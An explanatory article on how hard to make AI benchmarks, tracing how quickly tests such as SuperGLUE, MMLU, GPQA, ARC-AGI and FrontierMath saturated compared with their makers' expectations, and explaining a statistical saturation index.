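# How hard to make AI benchmarks when models improve faster than expected

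## What is a benchmark, and when has it become too easy?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or faults to repair in real software. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a much-cited definition from Raji and colleagues, which adds that the dataset and the metric together represent some task or ability. A score is therefore evidence about that wider task or ability, but it is good evidence only while the questions are suitably hard for the models being tested. Most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

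### How a score comes about

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 short science questions, each with one correct answer. To test a model, an evaluator puts each question in a prompt that explains how to format the answer, chooses settings such as how long the model may reason, and collects the 500 replies. A grader then compares each reply with the answer key. The grader may be a few lines of code or, if a correct answer can be worded in many ways, a second language model. If the model gets 130 questions right, its score is 26%.

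Choices made at each step can change the result. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and settings. That six-point difference is about 12 questions, and chance alone can produce a difference that large. These choices matter more when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Switching the scaffold, the software that runs the agent, changed GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

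Many people still act on these numbers. Researchers in AI laboratories use them to guide their work. In his GPT-4-era essay *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei described good evaluations as the objective function for AI researchers, meaning the quantity their work aims to raise. Organisations that buy AI systems also read scores, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drafted its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), partly for these organisations.

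Governments also use benchmarks to judge how advanced foreign models are. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 16 benchmarks for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It concluded that the model, the most capable Chinese one it had tested, trailed the frontier (the most capable models of the day) by about eight months. The developer's own selection of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint effort by the British and American institutes, tested the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and published the results days before the planned release of its weights. In the European Union, benchmark scores can have legal consequences. Article 51 of the AI Act allows benchmarks to be used in judging whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which would classify it as a model with systemic risk. One study in the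 Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using a set of existing benchmarks to make that judgement.

### The life of one test

Suppose the designers of the 500-question test decide how hard to make the questions in January, when the best model can answer 25 of them (5%), and publish the test in October. The nine months in between are the lead time. By October a newer model can answer 130, so the launch score, the best model's score at publication, is 26%.

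Suppose also that 15 of the questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answers everything correctly then scores 485 out of 500, or 97%. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score a model that is always right can get, given wrong keys and faulty grading. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the noise ceiling, which in this example is 71 percentage points at launch.

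Two years after publication, the three best models score 470, 473 and 476. On a test this long, two equally able models can easily differ by six answers by chance, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the three is best. The test has reached saturation, which means the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. Its useful life, the time from publication to saturation, was two years.

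### Why scores follow an S-curve

Scores rarely rise in a straight line, because questions differ in difficulty and a model's rising ability passes their difficulty levels at different times. CAISI's method comes from the theory of school examinations and treats models as students. Every model has an ability θ, every question has a difficulty δ on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 98% when it is four units above.

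Let the 500 questions come in five batches of 100, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Nine models sit the test, each one unit more able than the last. Leaving the faulty keys aside, the formula gives these expected results (the last column comes into play further down):

| Ability of model | Correct answers | Score | Log-odds of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 19 | 4% | −3.21 |
| −3 | 46 | 9% | −2.29 |
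| −2 | 95 | 19% | −1.45 |
| −1 | 167 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 0 | 250 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 333 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 405 | 81% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 454 | 91% | 2.29 |
| 4 | 481 | 96% | 3.21 |

The steps in ability are equal, but the first adds 27 correct answers, the middle two add 83 each, and the last adds 27. A weak model has a fair chance only on the easiest batch. In the middle of the range, an improvement raises scores on several batches at once. At the top, the few questions a model still gets wrong are mostly in the hardest batch.

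Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. In their equation, score = σ(α(C − D)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is gentler when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It fits well where data are plentiful, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that had more than 40 scores. They acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general level implied. Real curves can also span less than the full range from 0% to 100%, because blind guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test and errors in the benchmark can keep the top score below 100%.

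The S-curve describes how scores change with ability. Scores follow the same shape over time only if ability rises fairly steadily. It did in the data that Ho and colleagues had up to late 2025, rising by about 0.55 of their units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Converting scores to log-odds makes this steadiness visible. The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, or ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. A score of 50% gives 0, and 90%, with odds of 9 to 1, gives 2.20. In the table above, the gain from one model to the next varies threefold when measured in correct answers but only between 0.69 and 0.92 in log-odds, so the S-curve becomes nearly a straight line.

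The conversion also shows that a gain of the same number of points takes more improvement when the score is already high. Going from 50% to 57% adds 0.28 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 97% adds 1.28, more than four times as much. The raw conversion misleads close to a noise ceiling, though. Even a perfect model cannot pass 97% on the invented test, so its log-odds cannot exceed 3.48. An analyst who knows the ceiling can correct for this by measuring p as a share of the attainable score.

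### Three meanings of "solved"

When people say that AI has solved a benchmark, they may mean that a model has matched a human baseline, that it has reached the noise ceiling, or that the test no longer separates the best models. These can happen years apart on the same test.

Suppose working scientists average 70% on the 500 questions. A model that scores 71% has matched this human baseline. Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) observes. But models that pass the baseline can still be easy to tell apart, for example at 71% and 85%, so Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) leave human performance out of their definition of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They add that good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. Beating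 people on a narrow test also doesn't show general ability. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) gives the example of a calculator, which is better than people at arithmetic but isn't smarter than they are.

A model has reached a benchmark's noise ceiling when its remaining "errors" come from flaws in the test. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark he had long used, because with GPT-4 a "wrong" answer had become more likely to reflect a mistake in the answer key than one by the model. Akhtar and colleagues count convergence near the ceiling of a valid test as possible evidence of real mastery. Finding the ceiling is difficult because somebody has to recheck the answer key question by question, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in. That is practical for a survey of many benchmarks, but it puts the leading model at the ceiling by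 definition, even when a later model could score much higher.

Anyone choosing between models needs a benchmark that still separates them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also near the ceiling, and they turn this test into a numerical index. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "saturation" more loosely, for any narrowing of the range over which a benchmark can distinguish models, "often but not always" near the top of the scale. Under either definition, no fixed score, such as 90%, marks saturation, because the point depends on which models are compared and how noisy the test is.

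CAISI's figures for four models put saturated tests next to tests that still work:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| CAISI's overall estimate, in points | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

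On CAISI's overall scale, a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds are roughly twelve times as high, yet the two models tie on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition problems. Their scores differ by 34 percentage points on PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

### Too hard is also a failure

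A test on which every model scores zero also can't distinguish between them. Statisticians call this a floor effect, and they call the same problem at the top of the scale a ceiling effect. Ho and colleagues give an example of each. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later models o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

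The formula for a single question shows why. If a question's difficulty matches a model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. On a question four units too easy, the same improvement raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%, and on one four units too hard, from 1.8% to 4.7%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) bases its economic model of benchmarks on a curve of this kind, in which a question best distinguishes between models when its difficulty equals the ability of the frontier models. The paper assumes that shape and does not estimate it, but the shape also follows from the examination formula.

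A large part of a real test can fail to distinguish between models in this way. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, reports that all twelve models in its trial gave identical answers to 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions did not help rank the models. The test's makers had aimed to cover the field, and they concluded that covering a field and distinguishing between models are different goals.

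Unlike saturation, bunching at a low score can end. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation and point out that a new kind of model may make the test able to distinguish between models again. Until then, partial credit can help separate them. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model did not reach the last stage of a software attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average. Because the benchmark also records earlier stages, UK AISI / CAISI could still place Kimi K3, at 32%, above an older Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%.

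Ihle and Bynke (2026), in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. In their example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath locates a model on Epoch AI's general capability index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points. They warn that their calculation assumes too much noise at the extremes, so the true difference in precision is probably smaller.

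A designer can widen a test's range by varying the difficulty of its questions, but the test then measures improvement less precisely. With the five batches of the invented test, a one-unit improvement from the midpoint adds 83 correct answers, and scores run from 5% to 90% over 6.6 units of ability. If all 500 questions were equally hard, the same improvement would add 116 correct answers, but scores would run from 5% to 90% over only 5.1 units. Adding questions makes the test more precise without narrowing its range, but someone has to write and check them.

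### Difficulty for models that do not yet exist

Designers can measure difficulty only on the models they have, but the test has to work on later ones. If the best models gain one unit of ability every four months, they gain 2.25 units in the nine months before the invented test is published, which raises their score from 25 correct answers in January to 130 in October. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a launch score between 0.1% and 10%. Designers following that advice would have thought in January that the score was safely within the range, but by publication it was well above it. The models would then need about six more units, or two years, to reach 473 correct answers.

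If progress is twice as fast, with the same questions and the same nine months of preparation, models score about 62% when the test opens, and it stays useful for about seven months. Doubling the pace cuts the test's useful life by more than two thirds because preparation still takes nine months. The designers had to set the difficulty in January, without knowing which of the two rates would hold.

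## How long did well-known benchmarks last, against what their makers expected?

Few launch papers predict how long a benchmark will last, which is the only kind of expectation that can be checked against the calendar. Most describe how poorly models did at the time, and some add what sort of advance a good score would need.

The end of a benchmark's life is hard to date too. The table below uses the day a model passed the human baseline or, failing that, 90%, because papers and company announcements record those dates and hardly anyone records saturation. Some benchmarks still distinguished between models for another year, so the dates understate useful life. Many of the recent scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, and from the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field. An asterisk marks a score from different questions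 or test conditions than the launch score, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Launch | Launch score | Expectation at launch | Passed human baseline or 90% | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Apr 2018 | 66.5 | "diverse and difficult" | Jul 2019 (human) | 91 (2022) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | gaps "challenging to close" | Jan 2021 (human) | 91 (2022) |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 44% | every subject needs large improvements | Dec 2023 (human) | 91%* (early 2026, MMLU-Pro) |
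| MATH | Mar 2021 | 7% | larger models alone will not do it | 2024 (90%) | 95%* (Sep 2024, 500 problems) |
| BIG-Bench | Jun 2022 | "poor in absolute terms" | beyond current models | Apr 2022 (average person, 58 tasks) | replaced by harder versions |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Oct 2022 | 74% | tasks on which models had trailed people | at launch (human) | 93% (Jun 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | a test bed for supervising future AI | Dec 2024 (human) | 96% (Sep 2026) |
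| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | 2% | progress means more autonomous models | see next row | 77%* (Feb 2026, Verified) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | a more reliable SWE-bench | below 90% in Feb 2026 | 77% (Feb 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | out of reach of existing methods | Dec 2024 (contest target, 85%) | 98.5% (Sep 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 10% | easy for people, hard for AI | 2026 (90%) | 95% (Sep 2026) |
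| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | under 1% | people will stay more efficient | Sep 2026 (human)* | 63%, or 99.9%* (Sep 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | under 2% | "several years at least" (Tao) | below 90% in Jun 2026 | 87%* (Jun 2026, corrected) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | mid-2025 | 13% (Oct 2025) | some problems perhaps unsolved "for decades" | Sep 2026 (90%)* | 98%* (Sep 2026, corrected) |
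| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | 2.5% | a common basis for tracking automation | not yet | 41.3% (Nov 2026) |

### SuperGLUE, a replacement that soon needed replacing

In April 2018, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tests of English understanding into one score. Its makers wanted the set to be "both diverse and difficult". They chose existing datasets that researchers already considered challenging, and criticised an earlier collection for including tasks so nearly solved that evaluators learned little from them. The best early system scored 66.5. BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, scored 80.2, and by early July 2019 another model had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 that the makers gave as human performance.

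Much of the same team had already built a successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), and had explicitly screened its tasks for difficulty. They put out a public call, received about 30 proposals, and tested both a BERT-based system and ordinary people on the promising ones. They dropped a task if the machine already did well or if people needed long training to do it. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE. The best baseline system scored 71.5 against an estimated 89.8 for people, and the gap was 35 points on one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to.

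The paper gives no date for closing the gaps between models and people, but the makers believed the gaps would be "challenging to close". They expected significant progress to need substantive innovations in areas such as transfer learning, in which a model trained on one kind of data applies what it has learned to another. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the best score had risen from about 56% to 86.3% since GLUE's launch. People were still nearly eight points ahead, and despite that progress, the makers expected the remaining gap to be difficult to close.

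Most of the overall gap closed within six months. RoBERTa, which kept BERT's design but trained for longer on more text, scored 84.6 that summer. Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019, bringing the total gain to 17.4 of the original 18.3 points. The rest of the gap didn't close until January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa and a Google system both narrowly beat the human score.

SuperGLUE's makers were right that progress would need work on transfer learning, which is what T5 was. But the first 13 points of improvement came from RoBERTa, which was largely BERT trained for longer, and that is hard to call a substantive innovation. The launch score also made the gap to human performance look larger than it was, because every serious baseline in the paper was built on BERT, and by the July revision the leading model was already eight points ahead of BERT on GLUE.

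Contextual AI, a company whose staff included the makers of an earlier chart of benchmark saturation, wrote in a 2023 retrospective that GLUE was saturated within a year and SuperGLUE "even faster". That is wrong by the retrospective's own measure, passing human performance, which took about 15 months on GLUE and about 20 on SuperGLUE. The claim is right in a looser sense, since the top SuperGLUE score was less than a point below the human score after five months. Most college-educated English speakers could do the tasks, so there was little to measure above the human score either.

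### MMLU, MATH and BIG-Bench

The next generation of tests used harder material. In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, scored 44%, and they wrote that in every subject the best models needed substantial improvements to reach expert level. Their statement covered only the models of 2020. In 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the estimated expert score of 89.8%.

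MMLU lasted more than three years, about twice as long as SuperGLUE. Chen (2026), in *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, attributes this partly to its deliberate spread of subjects. That may be so, though a broad test released when models were improving more slowly would have lasted well anyway. Its ten-option successor, MMLU-Pro (2024), didn't last as long. By early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87%, within just over four points of one another, according to Stanford HAI.

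The MATH paper, also by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), gave the most specific expectation of the group. The benchmark has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model tested solved 6.9%. By extending the trend between model size and score, the paper estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. It concluded that making models larger would be impractical if the trend held, and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

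Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. The extrapolation had called for about 10^23 times as many to reach a lower score. But it covered only making models larger, and Google also changed the method: it trained Minerva on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. The paper was right that size alone was the wrong approach, but it gave no indication that another approach would work in little more than a year. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark. The independent tester Artificial Analysis now lists that subset, along with MMLU-Pro, under "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

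BIG-Bench (2022), by some 450 authors, set out to collect tasks that they believed were beyond the language models of the time. That belief was already partly out of date when the paper appeared, because two months earlier Google had reported that its PaLM model beat the average human rater across 58 of the tasks.

Suzgun and colleagues then grouped 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater into a set called BIG-Bench Hard. They also showed that asking OpenAI's Codex to reason step by step let it beat that average on 17 of the 23. The tasks had looked hard largely because of how evaluators had asked the questions. In 2023 Contextual AI still singled out BIG-Bench Hard as the one well-known test with comparatively low scores. A year later Anthropic reported a score of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025 a Google DeepMind team released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which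 replaced each task with a harder one of the same type. The best reasoning model initially scored 45% on it.

### GPQA, the counterexample

GPQA arguably lasted best. Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its makers wanted to study how people can supervise an AI system that can answer questions they can't, so they needed questions that intelligent non-specialists would usually get wrong. The non-specialists they recruited averaged 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

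A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist tried it and commented. The writer could then revise it, after which another specialist validated it and then non-specialists tried it. Chen says the payments rewarded questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, uses GPQA to show that a benchmark can outlive a change in how models work. It came out before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, "were even on the horizon". Those models raised scores sharply from late 2024, but he says GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its launch. Some mathematics tests that people had thought hard were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. Burnham attributes the difference to effort and expense.

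Models passed the human baseline much sooner than that. Stanford HAI puts experts at 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, 13 months after launch and seven months quicker than SuperGLUE. OpenAI had claimed the milestone in September because the experts it hired scored only about 70%. Burnham's two years therefore depend on the test still separating models for another year after they passed the human level, as the best score climbed to 93%. A benchmark can do that if its questions have firm answers, but SuperGLUE could not because its human score was close to its ceiling.

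Six recent models in OpenAI's table now score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA, a spread of about seven questions, which is less than changing the prompt and settings can cause. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but declared it clearly saturated.

Burnham chose GPQA as a favourable example when arguing that benchmarks are not doomed. GPQA lasted two years, which is less than MMLU did but looks long because models improved so quickly in that period. It is harder to say whether GPQA lasted because it was carefully reviewed. FrontierMath also took a great deal of expert time, and its hardest tier did not last as long.

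### SWE-bench and the Remote Labor Index

SWE-bench tested models on practical software work instead of exam questions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took 2,294 real problem reports from open-source software projects and asked models to write the fixes. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The makers described progress on the test as a step towards more practical and autonomous models, without saying when they expected high scores.

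Most of the later scores are from a different test, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human programmers had checked, and OpenAI reported a score of 33% for GPT-4o. In February 2026 the top score was about 77% when every model used the same simple agent software. This does not conflict with Stanford HAI's statement that performance on Verified rose to "close to 100%" in 2025, because Stanford's chart shows scores as a percentage of a human baseline. Scale AI had meanwhile built a new test with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5 scored only 23% in September 2025. A year later, the coding results in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include any version of SWE-bench.

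The Remote Labor Index is the youngest of these work tests that still leaves plenty of room for higher scores. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in "Remote Labor Index", gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and had people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. They offered the index as a common basis for tracking automation. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of two slightly older leading models. The index is now at its most useful for comparing leading models, since it puts 20 points between such close rivals.

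### Five years, then eighteen months, then six

The ARC-AGI series allows a cleaner comparison because the same people kept the same aim through three versions. François Chollet published the first in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet judged that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could tackle the benchmark directly.

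François Chollet's expectation for ARC held for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the tasks, and four years later the best score was still about a third. In December 2024, o3 used a very large computing budget to reach 87.5%, above the contest's target of 85%. ARC's five years is the longest life in the table, but language models' scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale for most of that time.

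ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and even reasoning models scored in the single digits. By February 2026 a version of Gemini 3 scored 84.6%, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. The third version replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. It measures efficiency as well as success, by comparing the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. Chen reports that leading models initially scored below 1%.

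ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before launch, the benchmark's makers hypothesised that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that even a model that solved a game would explore more clumsily than a person. About six months after launch, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The makers now observe that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

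Astra's score depends heavily on the software around it. It got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup, which keeps only the notes the model writes. It got 99.9% with a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps, and the efficiency result also comes from that setup. Judged by the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 still leaves room for improvement, though scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in half a year.

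### FrontierMath and the mathematicians

FrontierMath is the benchmark for which experts came closest to saying how long it would last. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A computer can check each answer. Leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Epoch AI showed some of the hardest ones to winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Terence Tao thought these problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time.

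Epoch AI also asked the mathematicians when AI would do research. Richard Borcherds guessed, with wide uncertainty, that it would overtake people in about ten years. Tao did not expect it to do unassisted research within three or four years. FrontierMath scores cannot settle these predictions, which concern finding and proving new theorems, but they can be used to check Tao's remark about the benchmark's problems.

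Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version, which solved about 10%, so the surprisingly high first score was partly due to how much computing OpenAI had used. Progress then looked moderate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists GPT-5 as the leader in September 2025, at 24.83%. Ten months after the launch, "several years" was still a reasonable guess for how long the benchmark would last.

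Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 problems of the first three tiers to see how many it could solve with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points at first to 1.5 at the end. Pooling all the models that Epoch AI had tried brought the total to 57%. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70%, but its estimate did not cover later models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% in a standard test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This was nineteen months after the launch, sooner than the several years expected.

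By then Epoch AI had built a harder set of 50 problems, Tier 4, which it finished in mid-2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers designed the problems as short research projects. Epoch AI openly wanted them to last. At a symposium for the problem writers, it had judges award a prize based partly on which problems they expected to "resist AI solution the longest". It also suggested, in a description of the tier quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades".

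FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about 14 months rather than "decades", although early results were consistent with the longer estimate. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems it tests on (two more are public samples), or 13%, and early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a team of agents with no limit on computing power, solved 23 of the 48. Fable 5 reached 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra 97.6% in September. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had managed before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

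The scores before and after May 2026 come from different versions of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review that month flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and the June and September figures use a corrected set. If a third of the 48 problems in Tier 4 had wrong answers, a perfect model could have scored only about 32, and the co-mathematician's 23 would already have been more than 70% of the attainable score. Some of the apparent leap in early summer therefore comes from correcting the test. The prediction was still wrong, because the models reached high scores on the sound problems.

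In autumn 2025 the tiers still ranked difficulty as the mathematicians had intended. GPT-5 scored 29% on the first three, and the stronger GPT-5 Pro scored only 13% on the fourth. By the following June, Fable 5, two generations later, scored 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on the top one, so the mathematicians' ranking no longer matched which problems were harder for the model.

### What the makers can be held to

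Stanford HAI writes that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". That is about right for Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, but too strong for the whole table, because later readers only inferred that the makers of most of the benchmarks intended them to last for years. Nobody can show, for example, that the SWE-bench team expected a slower climb from 2%. Not every maker counts a short life as failure, either. ARC Prize says it designs its series to evolve with the models, and Burnham told Epoch AI's podcast that even a benchmark already saturated on release is useful, since it turns a vague impression of progress into a number.

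Except for BIG-Bench Hard, which a better prompt overcame at once, the benchmarks were too hard for the models their makers tried. Several makers were also right about what progress would take. MATH needed new methods and got them, and something similar is true of the first ARC-AGI and, less clearly, of SuperGLUE. But they assumed that a benchmark requiring a new idea would last a long time, which doesn't follow. With thousands of researchers looking for new ideas and a public leaderboard to reward them, MATH lasted 15 months and ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years.

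When people did predict how long a benchmark would last, or what would stay hard for models, they underestimated AI progress. Tao's "several years" and the "decades" predicted for Tier 4 were both too long, and the human advantage in efficiency disappeared within months of ARC-AGI-3's launch. These are only three statements, and two concern the same benchmark during unusually fast progress in mathematics. But designers who know the pattern still make this mistake. Tom Adamczewski, who built the programming benchmark MirrorCode at Epoch AI to be very hard, said before its release that models had already saturated many of its early tasks. He concluded that a designer who thinks the bar is high enough, even after allowing for AI progress, "might still be underestimating it".

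A very low launch score did not guarantee that a benchmark would last either. GPQA's launch score was 39%, and it separated models for about two years. ARC-AGI-3's was below 1%, yet within six months a model had scored at or near the maximum, depending on the setup. A score of 0% from today's models is therefore weak evidence of how long a test will stay useful. The comparison doesn't show that an easier start is better, because the two benchmarks belong to different periods.

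The MATH paper's expectation was the furthest off, but it is also the easiest to learn from. Because the paper gave a figure of 10^35 parameters and the trend behind it, a reader in 2022 could see which assumption had failed, that models would keep answering in the same way and only grow. SuperGLUE's "challenging to close" was too vague to show what had gone wrong. If the SuperGLUE team had predicted a specific time, such as one year or three, the field could have measured the error and corrected for it when setting the difficulty of the next test.

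## Do most benchmarks run out early, or only the famous ones?

In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says most AI benchmarks seem to saturate within months, and really good ones may last a year or two. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 fit this description, but people talk about them partly because models caught up so fast, so we can't tell from such cases how often benchmarks run out early.

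A list of benchmark lifespans is also biased if it includes only benchmarks that have already saturated. Suppose ten benchmarks came out three years ago, five saturated after one year, and the other five still work. The average lifespan is one year for the saturated five but at least two years for all ten.

A fairer test uses benchmarks chosen by a rule that ignores how long they lasted. Akhtar and colleagues did this with 60 benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports on new models, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring and enough recent results. They then added some from other sources, partly to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers recorded the five best scores on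 each benchmark and 14 of its properties, such as its age, size and answer format.

The rule favours well-known benchmarks, but not ones that models beat quickly. It may even have excluded some of those beaten fastest, since a benchmark that lasts only months might never get into five reports. The study also covered only text benchmarks. In May 2026 Epoch AI described short, text-only, easily graded tests as an obsolete recipe, and considered tests with images far from saturated. The study's results therefore apply to popular text benchmarks, and the share could be quite different for other kinds.

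### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues measure how far apart the best and fifth-best models are, compared with the difference that chance could produce. Suppose that on a test of 400 questions the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%. The calculation has four steps:

1. Shrink the test. The formula replaces the number of questions, n, with its square root, so 400 questions count as 20.
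2. Estimate the noise. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap, is √(0.92 × 0.08/20 + 0.89 × 0.11/20) = 0.093, or 9.3 percentage points.
3. Divide the gap by the noise. This gives R = 0.03/0.093 = 0.32.
4. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. The index is exp(−R²) = 0.90.

An index of 1 means the two models are tied, and an index near 0 means they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

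The first step has a large effect. With the same scores but all 400 questions in the formula, the standard error is only 2.1 points, R is 1.45 and the index is 0.12, which the paper would class as "low".

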